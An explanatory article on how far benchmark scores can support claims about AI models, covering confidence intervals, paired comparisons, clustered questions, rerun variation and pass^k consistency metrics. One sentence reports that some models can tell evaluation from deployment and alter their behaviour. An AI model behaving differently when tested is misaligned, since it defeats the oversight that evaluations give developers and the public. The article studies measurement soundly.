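# How precisely benchmark and evaluation results can support claims about AI behaviour

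## What an evaluation result is and what it can be asked to show

An evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is any procedure that measures what the system does on chosen tasks. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring rule, so that people can compare systems. Each question or task is an item, and each attempt by a model at an item is a run. Benchmarks in roughly their present form date from the late 1980s. The American defence research agency DARPA had spent years funding research that promised major advances in machine translation and object recognition, and wanted to know whether anything had improved. It published data for a concrete problem and scored every competitor on further data that none of them had seen (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025, *The Benchmarking Epistemology*).

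Developers now announce new models with tables of benchmark scores. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) points out that the EU's AI Act also gives benchmarks a role in showing that high-risk systems are accurate and robust, and in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Scores that were once used to rank entries in a contest are now used to support claims about what a system can do, how reliably it does it and whether it is safe, and they support some claims much better than others.

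### From answers to a score

In a hypothetical evaluation, a team gives a language model 500 multiple-choice science questions, once each, and the model gets 400 right. For each question, a program puts the question in a prompt, sends it to the company that hosts the model, searches the response for a letter, compares that letter with the answer key, and records 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is 0.8, or 80%.

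The set-up is everything around the model in this chain: the prompt, the settings, the tools, the provider, and the limits on time and output length. If the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools, the set-up also includes a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps.

Each link can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, sent the same questions to the same freely downloadable models through different hosting companies. Some hosts cut responses off early or returned nothing, and some rejected requests that came too fast. Epoch AI retried each failure up to three times and marked it wrong if it still failed, which lowered those hosts' scores. Some of the 100 "wrong" answers in the invented example could likewise be responses that were cut off.

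### Five claims from one score

People hang quite different claims on a result like this. In rising order of ambition:

1. This model got 80% on these questions in this set-up.
2. It would get about 80% on similar questions.
3. It is better than another model.
4. It has an ability, such as scientific reasoning.
5. It will behave this way in use.

The first is a record of something that happened. It needs only a correct answer key, a working scorer and a full description of the set-up.

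Moving to similar questions takes an assumption about where the 500 came from. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The score then estimates the model's average over that population. The standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates, due to chance, depends only on the share of right answers *p* and the number of items *n*:

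$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018$$

The standard error of the 80% score is 1.8 percentage points. A confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. Here that is 3.5 points, which gives an interval from about 76.5% to 83.5%.

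The 95% describes how reliable the method is over repeated use. If many teams each drew 500 fresh questions and built an interval this way, about 95 in every 100 of their intervals would contain the true value. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns against the common misreading that one particular interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

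Because the interval's width shrinks with the square root of *n*, halving it takes four times as many questions. With 50 questions instead of 500, the same 80% score would have an interval from 69% to 91%.

According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, all this holds only if the items are independent of the model, are drawn independently from the same distribution, and are numerous enough. The second condition often fails unnoticed because test-makers write several questions about one passage or generate many problems from one template. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew sets of 100 maths problems from a large pool. The score typically differed from its average by 2.7 points when the 100 problems came from 100 templates and by 9.2 points when they came from 10, but the simple formula gave intervals of about the same width in both cases.

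Qiu's correction, an old one from survey statistics, multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error) by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of items per source and ρ is the correlation between results on items from the same source. If the 500 science questions are really 50 passages with ten questions each, and ρ is 0.2, the variance grows 2.8-fold. The standard error then rises from 1.8 to 3.0 points and the interval widens to roughly 74% to 86%, which a reader could not tell from the score of 80% alone.

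The interval also applies only to the claim about similar questions. The American standards agency NIST distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance across the wider universe of questions like them. The usual interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy, according to NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. The 500 questions in the test are fixed, so the only randomness left is in how the model answers them.

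A claim that one model is better than another depends on two scores, each with its own error. If the other model got 390 of the 500, the gap is 2 percentage points. Treating the two scores as independent, the interval for the gap runs from about −3 to +7, so we can't tell from this test which model is better. A paired comparison, which uses the difference on each question, usually gives a narrower interval. Such close results are common. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou and Wen (2026) ranked 16 models on 99 programming problems, and 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking were too close to separate.

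However, we can sometimes be more confident that one model is better than another than we can be about how well either performs. ImageNet is a set of labelled photographs that served for years as the main test of image recognition. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when Recht and colleagues rebuilt its test set in 2019 using the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their order stayed the same. Claims that one model beat another therefore mostly held, even though claims of a particular error rate for image recognition were wrong.

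The claim that a model *has an ability* goes beyond what sampling statistics can support. It depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability or tendency it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of competition maths papers that students sit without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not predict how a model handles larger numbers. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only about half of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Where the articles defined what was being measured, nearly half of the definitions were contested.

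The last claim, about behaviour in use, also requires that results under test conditions carry over to real conditions, which is usually called external validity. Real users phrase things badly, leave out facts and change their minds, and their tasks are seldom multiple choice. Fewer than one in ten of the benchmarks in the same review used complete real-world tasks. According to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, the work of more than a hundred experts, concluded that current evaluation techniques often fail to predict real-world performance.

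### Precise and wrong

Precision is how closely estimates would cluster if someone repeated the whole measurement. Bias is an error in one direction that adding more items or runs does not remove. Generality is the range of questions, set-ups and situations over which a result holds. A result can be precise but also biased and limited to a narrow range of conditions, and the arithmetic above will not reveal either problem.

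Suppose that 100 of the 500 science questions had been on the web with their answers, and that the model saw them in training and gets all 100 right from memory. It gets 300 of the other 400 right. The score is still 400 out of 500, and the interval still runs from 76.5% to 83.5%, but the model's accuracy on questions new to it is 75%, which lies outside that interval. If the team builds a test ten times as large from the same sources, with the same share of leaked questions, the interval shrinks to between 78.9% and 81.1%, but the score still overstates the model's accuracy on new questions by five percentage points.

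This is contamination, the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It is one of three main obstacles to supporting the more ambitious claims with a score, and it happens in practice. In 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor tried GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. Eriksson and colleagues report that GPT-4 regularly solved the easy problems posted before 5 September 2021 but none of those posted later.

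Bias can also come from the test material. Eriksson and colleagues describe an X-ray model that detected collapsed lungs with high accuracy. The model had learned to spot the chest drains used to treat the condition, which were visible in most of the positive images. When researchers removed the images with drains, performance fell by more than 20%. Testing the model on a thousand more X-rays from the same hospitals would have confirmed the original score without revealing the bias.

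Another obstacle is variation between runs. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of ten governments and blocs that work on AI measurement, notes that setting the temperature to zero does not fully remove the variation, because the way a provider batches requests can change outputs.

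How much variation between runs matters depends on what one wants to know. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of whether models can operate particle-physics software, had ten model installations each do the same 28 tasks five times. Their average scores varied little, with a typical spread of 1.3 points, but 49 of the 280 combinations of installation and task passed on some runs and failed on others. This is tolerable for someone choosing a model by its average score, but a single pass is much less informative for someone who needs a particular task done every time. Scores on small tests tend to vary more. For the Arabic-language models in *Jais 3* (2026), almost 90% of scores varied by less than a point over three runs, and the exceptions were mostly on benchmarks with only one or two hundred questions.

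Variation between runs is chance error, and averaging over runs reduces it. Chance also affects which items are in the test. With one run per item, the simple standard error covers both kinds of chance error, but it doesn't cover bias.

The remaining obstacle is dependence on context. A model may behave differently in different set-ups, so a score can be accurate for one set-up without holding for others, which is not really a measurement error. Epoch AI cites a report by the developer MiniMax that scores on tau-bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated user, differed by 23 points between MiniMax's own programming interface and the standard one. Not every such difference is an effect of context. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The formula above gives a margin of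 error of about 6 points either way on a test that small, and Epoch AI saw similar swings without changing anything.

The test itself is also a context that can affect behaviour. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models can tell evaluation from deployment and alter their behaviour accordingly. This is the most awkward form of the problem for safety claims, because models may recognise a larger or more careful test of the same kind just as easily.

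### Two disputes

Researchers disagree about how exact a regularity a score can reveal. A regularity is a pattern in a system's behaviour that one expects to hold in cases not yet observed, and every claim above the first asserts one. One view is that a model has a definite success rate on questions of a given kind, which better testing estimates more accurately. Miller's formulas assume such a rate. The ImageNet results suggest a looser view, in which scores shift with every change of data or set-up but rougher patterns, such as which model is ahead, persist. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore advise limiting the ImageNet claim to rankings. Rankings can be fragile too, so an approximate regularity is useful only if someone can say how approximate it is. In a 2017 contest to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out, which Freiesleben and Zezulka also examine, redrawing the test cases changed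 the winner for school grades more than half the time.

The other dispute is about how to report uncertainty. Of the 445 benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 16% used any uncertainty estimate or statistical test when comparing results. Miller wants a standard error beside every score. Bowyer and colleagues agree that scores need error bars but object to using the standard formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, where it tends to understate the uncertainty. In the extreme case where a model gets 20 out of 20 right, *p*(1 − *p*) is zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval (1927), which they recommend, gives about 84% to 100%. For 400 out of 500, it gives 76.3% to 83.3%, which is close to the standard formula's result, so the choice of formula makes little difference for large tests of independent questions.

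NIST wants evaluators to state which accuracy they are estimating and under what statistical assumptions, because the correct interval depends on which accuracy is being estimated. None of these proposals includes error from contamination or a poorly chosen test in the error bar. The official guidance does not fill this gap, because NAAIMES asks evaluators to report uncertainty but places the interpretation of results outside its scope.

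## Comparing two models on the same questions

In a hypothetical example, two models each answer the same 200 questions once. Model A gets 140 right (70%) and model B gets 150 right (75%). A buyer choosing between them wants to know whether B would also do better on other questions of this kind, or whether the 5-point gap is luck.

Someone who has only the two totals must treat them as separate samples. The variance of the difference between two independent scores is the sum of their variances, so

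$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{200} + \frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{200}} \approx 0.045$$

The standard error of the gap is about 4.5 points, and the 95% interval, which runs from about −4 to +14 points, includes zero.

This calculation treats the models as if they had sat different exams, a comparison that *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) also uses. A candidate who got 60% on last year's exam may have had easier questions than one who got 50% on this year's. If both sat the same exam, easier questions can't explain the 10-point gap, so it is stronger evidence that the first candidate is better.

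### What pairing removes

A and B did sit the same paper. A record of who got which question right contains more than the totals:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 125 | 15 |
| **A wrong** | 25 | 35 |

The models agree on 160 questions, and those questions are no help in choosing between them. Give each question +1 if only B got it right, −1 if only A did, and 0 otherwise. The average is (25 − 15)/200 = 0.05, the same 5-point gap as before. The variance of these values is the share of questions on which the models differ, minus the square of the average:

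$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.20 - 0.05^2}{200}} \approx 0.031$$

The standard error drops from 4.5 points to 3.1, and the interval now runs from about −1 to +11.

The improvement comes from the last term of a standard identity:

$$\mathrm{Var}(B - A) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B)$$

The covariance is positive when the two models tend to get the same questions right. The correlation is the covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and it is 0.5 in the invented case. This value is realistic, since Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular evaluations. At 0.5, pairing halves the variance. Doubling the number of questions would do the same, but pairing only requires keeping the question-by-question results.

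The gap doesn't settle which model is better, because their results differ on only 40 questions. If A and B were equally good, each of those questions would be equally likely to favour either model, like a fair coin toss. Forty tosses give a split at least as uneven as 25 to 15 about 15% of the time. B would have needed 27 of the 40 to get below the conventional threshold of 5%. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, a standard method for paired right-or-wrong results. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which introduces a language model for Yiddish, uses it to compare that model with Meta's Llama 3.1.

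Real comparisons are often inconclusive too. *DRBENCHER* (2026) compared several models on 268 questions, counting each question as right or wrong by majority vote over three runs. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1% and Gemini Flash 18.4%. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 24% of the time. The same 268 questions were more than enough to distinguish Opus from GPT-5.2, which scored 10.6%.

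A team can work out in advance how many questions it needs. Miller gives a formula for the number *n* that will detect a true gap δ with a chosen probability. For an 80% chance of detection at the 5% threshold, with one run per question, it comes to

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(B - A)}{\delta^2}$$

With the variance of the invented case (0.1975), detecting a true gap of 5 points requires about 620 questions with pairing and about 1,250 without. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point gap between models whose scores do not vary from run to run requires about 969 questions, and Miller concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. Many of the hardest current tests have far fewer, so gaps of a few points on them are mostly undetectable with one run per question.

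### Chance in the questions and chance in the answers

The 3.1 points combine two kinds of chance. Data noise comes from which questions happened to be in the test. Prediction noise comes from a model answering the same question differently on different runs. The law of total variance splits one from the other. If *D* is the difference between the models' scores on a question *x*, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(D) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[D \mid x]\big)}_{\text{data variance}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big(\mathrm{Var}[D \mid x]\big)}_{\text{prediction variance}}$$

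If both models were run on every question infinitely many times, each question would have an average difference between their scores. The data variance is how much these averages vary from question to question. The prediction variance is how much the differences from single runs vary around each question's average.

If a team runs each model *K* times on each of *n* questions and averages the results, the squared standard error becomes

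$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{data variance} + \frac{\text{prediction variance}}{K}\right)$$

Adding runs shrinks only the second term, while adding questions shrinks both. How much reruns help depends on the split between the two terms, and the counts of 25 and 15 are compatible with very different splits. The table gives the standard error for A and B, in percentage points, under two of these splits.

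| Runs per question | Prediction variance is 4 times data variance | Data variance is 4 times prediction variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Unlimited | 1.4 | 2.8 |

If the gap stayed at 5 points, four runs per question would settle the matter in the middle column, since the interval would be about 1 to 9. In the right-hand column no number of runs would settle it. (The gap need not stay at 5, of course. Reruns move the estimate as well as narrowing the interval.)

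Wang, a researcher at Meta, tested which column is closer to real models. The study uses millions of question-level results from public leaderboards and controlled experiments to compute the paired noise for every pair of models on a test. Where models gave several answers per question, it also splits that noise into its two parts. For MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, each model gave about 1,000 answers to each question.

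Prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500 its standard error was typically more than twice as large, so its variance was more than four times as large, which corresponds to the middle column or better. The imbalance was larger still for closely related models. In one experiment, two versions of a model, trained differently from the same starting point, attempted the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and the data part of the standard error was about a sixth of the prediction part. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference between the two versions. In a paired analysis the gap was 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. When Wang also averaged the scores over five successive snapshots of each version, the gap rose to 3.5 standard errors.

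Pairing and averaging work best together because they remove different sources of noise. Pairing cancels the difficulty that a question has for both models, but it doesn't reduce prediction noise, because the randomness in A's answer is independent of the randomness in B's. Averaging removes prediction noise but not the effect of difficulty. For typical pairs of models on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the smallest gap that reaches the 5% threshold at 12 points with neither technique, 8 with either one, and 2 to 4 with both.

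Wang also found that the total paired noise is easy to predict. For models of similar accuracy, the standard error of the gap between them is about the same as the standard error of one model's own score. In the invented case, the standard error is 3.2 points for A's score, 3.1 for B's, and 3.1 for the gap. A reader can therefore make a decent guess at the paired standard error from the two headline scores and the number of questions, without the question-by-question results.

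Wang explains this with a simple statistical model in which most questions are answered either nearly always correctly or nearly always incorrectly, and two similar models have the same success rate on any given question. All the paired noise is then prediction noise, with variance *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the models' accuracy. Real pairs also have some data noise, which the statistical model leaves out, but it still fits the measured totals well.

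There are exceptions. On multiple-choice tests where models do little better than guessing, the noise is closer to what unrelated models would produce. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the noise was prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, but the total hardly changed.

Miller uses an example to show why lowering the temperature can leave the total variance unchanged. Suppose a model's chance of being right on a true-or-false test is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The data variance is then 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so it is always right on half of the questions and always wrong on the rest. The prediction variance falls to zero, but the data variance rises to 1/4, so the total is the same. Lowering the temperature makes reruns agree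 with each other without making the score a better estimate. It also removes the possibility of averaging the noise away, and Miller advises against it for this purpose. If the model answers a multiple-choice question without reasoning first, it is better to score it by the probability it gives to the right letter, which eliminates prediction noise in a single pass.

Other recent studies seem to contradict Wang. On the programming problems that Zhou and Wen used, repeated runs of the same model on the same problem had correlations between 0.59 and 0.95. At 0.59, unlimited reruns would cut the standard error by about 23% compared with a single run, and at 0.95 by less than 3%. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of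 knowledge. Spending the budget on three runs of each question produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding questions first and then varying the prompts.

Most of the apparent conflict comes from estimating different things. These two studies concern the scores of single models, which vary a great deal with the difficulty of the questions each model happens to get. Comparing two models on the same questions cancels most of that variation. Reruns can therefore be very useful for finding out whether B beats A, even if they are nearly useless for estimating how good B is.

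If new questions are available and cost no more than reruns, they are the better choice in either case. With 400 runs per model, asking 400 questions once gives a variance of (data + prediction)/400, while asking 200 questions twice gives (2 × data + prediction)/400, which is never smaller. Reruns make sense when the supply of questions is fixed, as it is with most published benchmarks, or when their results save effort elsewhere. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that uses reruns for the second reason. It reruns selected tasks, checks how much the runs disagree, and uses low disagreement to justify a narrower interval. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, with 1,100 outputs per model, its intervals were a median of 30.6% narrower than those from randomly choosing what to run.

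Averaging can also make tiny differences look important. Wang imagines two models that are right 60% and 61% of the time on each of 100 true-or-false questions. Enough reruns will show that the second is better. But if each model answers by majority vote over many runs, both get every question right.

### Questions that come in groups

So far the 200 questions have been unrelated. Suppose instead that the test has 40 passages with five questions about each. A model that misreads a passage may get all five questions wrong, so the test provides less information than 200 unrelated questions would.

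Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, a technique from the social sciences. It adds a term to the ordinary variance:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2_{\text{clustered}} = \mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs } i,\,j \text{ in the same group}} (s_i - \bar{s})(s_j - \bar{s})$$

Here *sᵢ* is the score on question *i*, and *s̄* is the overall average. For every pair of questions in the same group, the formula multiplies their differences from the average. The product is positive when the model scored above average on both questions or below average on both. If results within a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel, leaving the ordinary formula. If results within each group are identical, each group counts as one question.

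Miller, who works at Anthropic, applied this to results from the company's own models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34, a factor of just over three. The questions estimated the score about as precisely as 1,030 unrelated ones would. The factor was 1.9 on MGSM, which has 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages, but only 1.1 on the reading test RACE-H, so the increase has to be measured for each test. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) put models through games with many repeated trials per condition. Resampling whole conditions gave intervals a median of 4.1 times as wide as treating every trial as independent.

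The precision of a comparison between two models depends on whether the differences between their scores are correlated within passages. A passage that is equally hard for both models doesn't affect the difference, but a passage on a subject that only B handles well can shift it on several questions at once. If the differences between A and B have a correlation of 0.1 within each passage, the design-effect formula that Qiu uses multiplies the variance by 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4. The standard error then rises from 3.1 to 3.7 points, which undoes about half of the reduction gained by pairing.

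Clustered standard errors need a good number of groups to work well. Qiu tested a related method, which resamples whole groups of results, on sets of 100 maths problems built from only 10 templates. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 51% of the time, and resampling whole templates raised that to 85%. For 40 programming tasks, coverage with group resampling was 53% when the tasks came from two code repositories and 0% when they all came from one, because a single group gives no information about how groups differ. Qiu proposes estimating the within-group correlation from other data, such as a pilot or other systems' published results on the same benchmark, and widening the interval accordingly. This raised coverage to between 93% and 98%. It worked for scores based on one attempt per problem, but much less well for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts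 succeeds.

### How small is too small?

The intervals above multiply a standard error by 1.96, a value taken from the normal distribution. Miller justifies this by the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent values are roughly normally distributed, however the individual values are distributed. Miller considers more elaborate methods unnecessary for ordinary tests with many questions.

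Bowyer and colleagues reply that the number of questions is often not large, and that tests are generally getting smaller because good questions are expensive. CUAD, a set of 510 contracts labelled with the help of law students and experienced attorneys, cost an estimated $2 million. One set of problems from AIME, an American maths competition, has 15 questions. Even a large benchmark can have few questions on a particular subtopic.

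Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests in which they knew the model's true accuracy. They drew 100 accuracies at random between 0 and 1, generated 200 tests for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. At 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and less often on shorter tests. The Wilson interval came close to its stated rate at every size. So did a Bayesian interval, calculated by treating all accuracies as equally likely at first and then updating on the results. The "exact" interval of Clopper and Pearson always contains the true accuracy at least as often as its stated rate, but Bowyer and colleagues consider it wider than necessary.

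Later work supports them on the direction of the error. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which used real evaluation data, a t-interval, slightly more cautious than the normal interval, contained the true value 86% of the time with 15 items, 94% with 50 and 95% with 100. The Wilson interval stayed near 96% throughout. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), the normal interval did worst on short tests that a model answers almost perfectly. The Wilson interval also fell short there, containing the true value 89% of the time with 11 items and a true accuracy of 95%.

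At 100 questions, the normal interval is about 9% too narrow according to Bowyer and colleagues' figures, which is a small error compared with the factor of three from ignoring clustering. Wang similarly says that with 100 questions the errors matter only in the tails. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal formula works when its assumptions hold, but they argue that nobody can tell in advance how many questions are enough, and that the better methods are about as easy to use and no worse on large tests. That seems right for a single score, where the only reason left to prefer the normal formula is habit.

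The dispute matters more for comparisons. A paired comparison depends on how many questions only one of the two models got right, and this number can be small even on a long test. For A and B it is 40 out of 200. If the models were equally good, the chance of a gap at least this large would be 11% by the normal approximation and 15% by the exact coin-toss calculation. Neither figure settles whether the models differ, but with a slightly larger gap, one method could give a figure below the 5% threshold and the other a figure above it. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, all the non-Bayesian intervals for paired differences contained the true difference much less often than they should have on small tests. When questions came in groups, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups was reliable at every test size. The simulated data followed the same pattern of grouping that this method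 assumes, which somewhat favours it.

A Bayesian analysis can also give the probability that B is better than A, which is what most people want to know. If every mix of the four outcomes (both right, both wrong, only A right, only B right) is assumed to be equally likely beforehand, the 25 questions that only B got right and the 15 that only A got right imply a probability of about 94% that B is better on questions like these. This is consistent with the gap not being statistically significant at the 5% threshold. That probability is enough reason for a buyer to pick B if the two models are equally priced, but a developer who wants to announce an improvement should run more questions.

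### A sample of what?

Every calculation that includes data noise treats the test questions as a sample from a larger set, but some tests are not samples. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test for which the authorities publish every question, so a learner needs to know only those. Unsolved problems in mathematics are similar, because a model's solution to an important one matters even if it is the only problem tested.

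If a claim covers only the 200 questions tested, there is no data noise, and only the variation between runs is left. In the right-hand column of the table above, data variance is four times prediction variance. On these 200 questions alone, the standard error of the gap is 1.4 points after a single run, so B is clearly ahead. For other questions of the same kind, it is still 3.1 points, and the comparison is open. Both results are correct, and the same thing happens with real models. NIST tested 22 models and found pairs that differed significantly in accuracy on the questions in the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, but not in estimated accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions.

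Statisticians faced this problem even with censuses, which count everybody. In *On the interpretation of censuses as samples*, Deming and Stephan (1941) agreed that a census must be complete as an inventory of the population on a given date. But they wrote that "a census is only a sample" when it is used to generalise or plan, because those uses draw conclusions about the future from past data. *Sample survey theory and methods*, a review of the field, traces to Deming's work the distinction between "enumerative" uses of data, which describe the units counted, and "analytic" uses, which draw conclusions beyond them. Most uses of benchmarks are analytic. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, describes a 200-item coding benchmark as one draw from the space of all coding problems.

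The sampling is less orderly than that description suggests. Miller's population of questions is, in the paper's words, "hypothetical, infinite, unseen", and benchmark authors seldom draw their questions at random. They write them or collect what they can find. The standard error then estimates how far the score would move if someone made more questions in the same way. No formula can establish whether those questions would resemble what a buyer needs.

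The choice of population also changes how wide the interval should be. Qiu shows this with MATH-500, whose problems fall into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty level. The ordinary 95% interval contained the true score 99% of the time when every simulated test kept the same mix of problems, but only 58% of the time when each test took all its problems from 12 of the combinations, so that the mix changed between tests. Someone who expects future problems to have the same mix can use the ordinary interval, but someone who expects the mix to change needs one about three times as wide. For A and B, the buyer has to decide whether the other questions come from the same 40 passages, from new passages of the same sort, or from documents the company's customers send in. The 3.7-point standard error applies to new passages of the same sort, and the 200 questions don't provide one for customers'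 documents.

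## Humanity's First Exam and answers that change between runs

Averaging over several runs makes a comparison between two models more precise, but the average doesn't show whether a model gets the same question right every time. Google DeepMind released a test of this, *Humanity's First Exam*, on 24 November 2026. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 544 easy prompts to 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs without steam at the front of a picture. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

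Each of the 136 prompt families has a seed prompt and three variants, which change the names, clause order or picture layout but require the same skill. Each model answered every prompt six times, without tools and at its provider's default sampling settings. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked the answers against a key.

Ordinary accuracy is pass@1, the share of runs that are right. Two similar-looking names stand for very different things: pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* runs is right, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* are right. If *c* of a model's *n* runs on a prompt were right, then

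$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fractions are based on the number of ways to pick *k* runs from the *n*. There are 15 ways to pick four runs from six. If one of the six was wrong, only five of those picks avoid it, so pass^4 is 33%.

| Right answers in six runs | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
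| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 93% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The family versions cover 16 answers, four to each of the four prompts. Family pass^4 is the probability that all 16 are right, which is the product of the four pass^4 values. Family pass@4 is the probability that at least one of the 16 is right, which is a very lenient standard. A model that gets one prompt right on three of its six runs scores 100% for the family, even if it is always wrong on the other three prompts.

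The top five models scored 96% to 98% on pass@1 and 100% on family pass@4, but averaged only 85.8% on family pass^4. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Small differences in pass@1 became large ones in family pass^4, where Claude Opus 5.5 trailed Astra by 29.4 points, compared with 6.6 on pass@1. With only 136 families, the 95% intervals for these family scores extend 4 to 8 points either way. The gap between Astra and Opus is far too big to be chance, but the order of the models ranked second to fifth is uncertain.

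### The same average from different patterns

A pass@1 of 90% can mean that a model has a 90% chance of being right on each prompt, which gives a pass^4 of 0.9⁴, or 66%. It can also mean that the model is always right on nine prompts in ten and always wrong on the tenth, which gives a pass^4 of 90%. Someone who needs a particular task done every day would much prefer the second model, once they had checked that it gets their task right. A check like that can't help with the first model, which has a 10% chance of failing at any task each time.

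In tests of real systems, stable averages have come with very different amounts of variation in individual results. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran the same model five times on 32 combinations of a task and a simulated user. The overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.9 on a scale of 100, but 16 of the combinations passed the formal checks in some runs and failed them in others. Of the rest, 15 passed every time and one failed every time. Averages were also steady in the particle-physics tests of *HEPToolBench 1.2*, but fewer than a fifth of the results were mixed.

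The gap between solving a task sometimes and solving it every time can be even wider on harder work. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran one agent three times on operations research problems, which use mathematics to plan or schedule something. In one group of 32 tasks, the agent solved 18 at least once but only seven on all three runs. In another group of 34, it solved 11 at least once but only one on all three runs. The higher figures are useful to a developer who can check solutions automatically and discard the bad ones, but not to a user who gets one answer and can't check it.

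### Failures that fall on the same prompts

If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of getting 16 answers in a row right is 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%. The top five models have about that accuracy, but their average family pass^4 is 85.8%. Their errors must therefore be clustered in relatively few families.

The published scores also show where the clustering is. The second column of figures in the table is calculated as if every run on every prompt had the same, independent chance of failing. The third is calculated from each model's measured pass^4, with independence assumed only between the four prompts in a family.

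| Model | pass@1 | If all 16 runs were independent | If only the four prompts were independent | Observed family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 59% | 63.0% |

Failures cluster almost entirely within single prompts. A model that gets a prompt wrong once is likely to get it wrong again, but is only slightly more likely than usual to fail the variants. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failures had them on just one of the four prompts.

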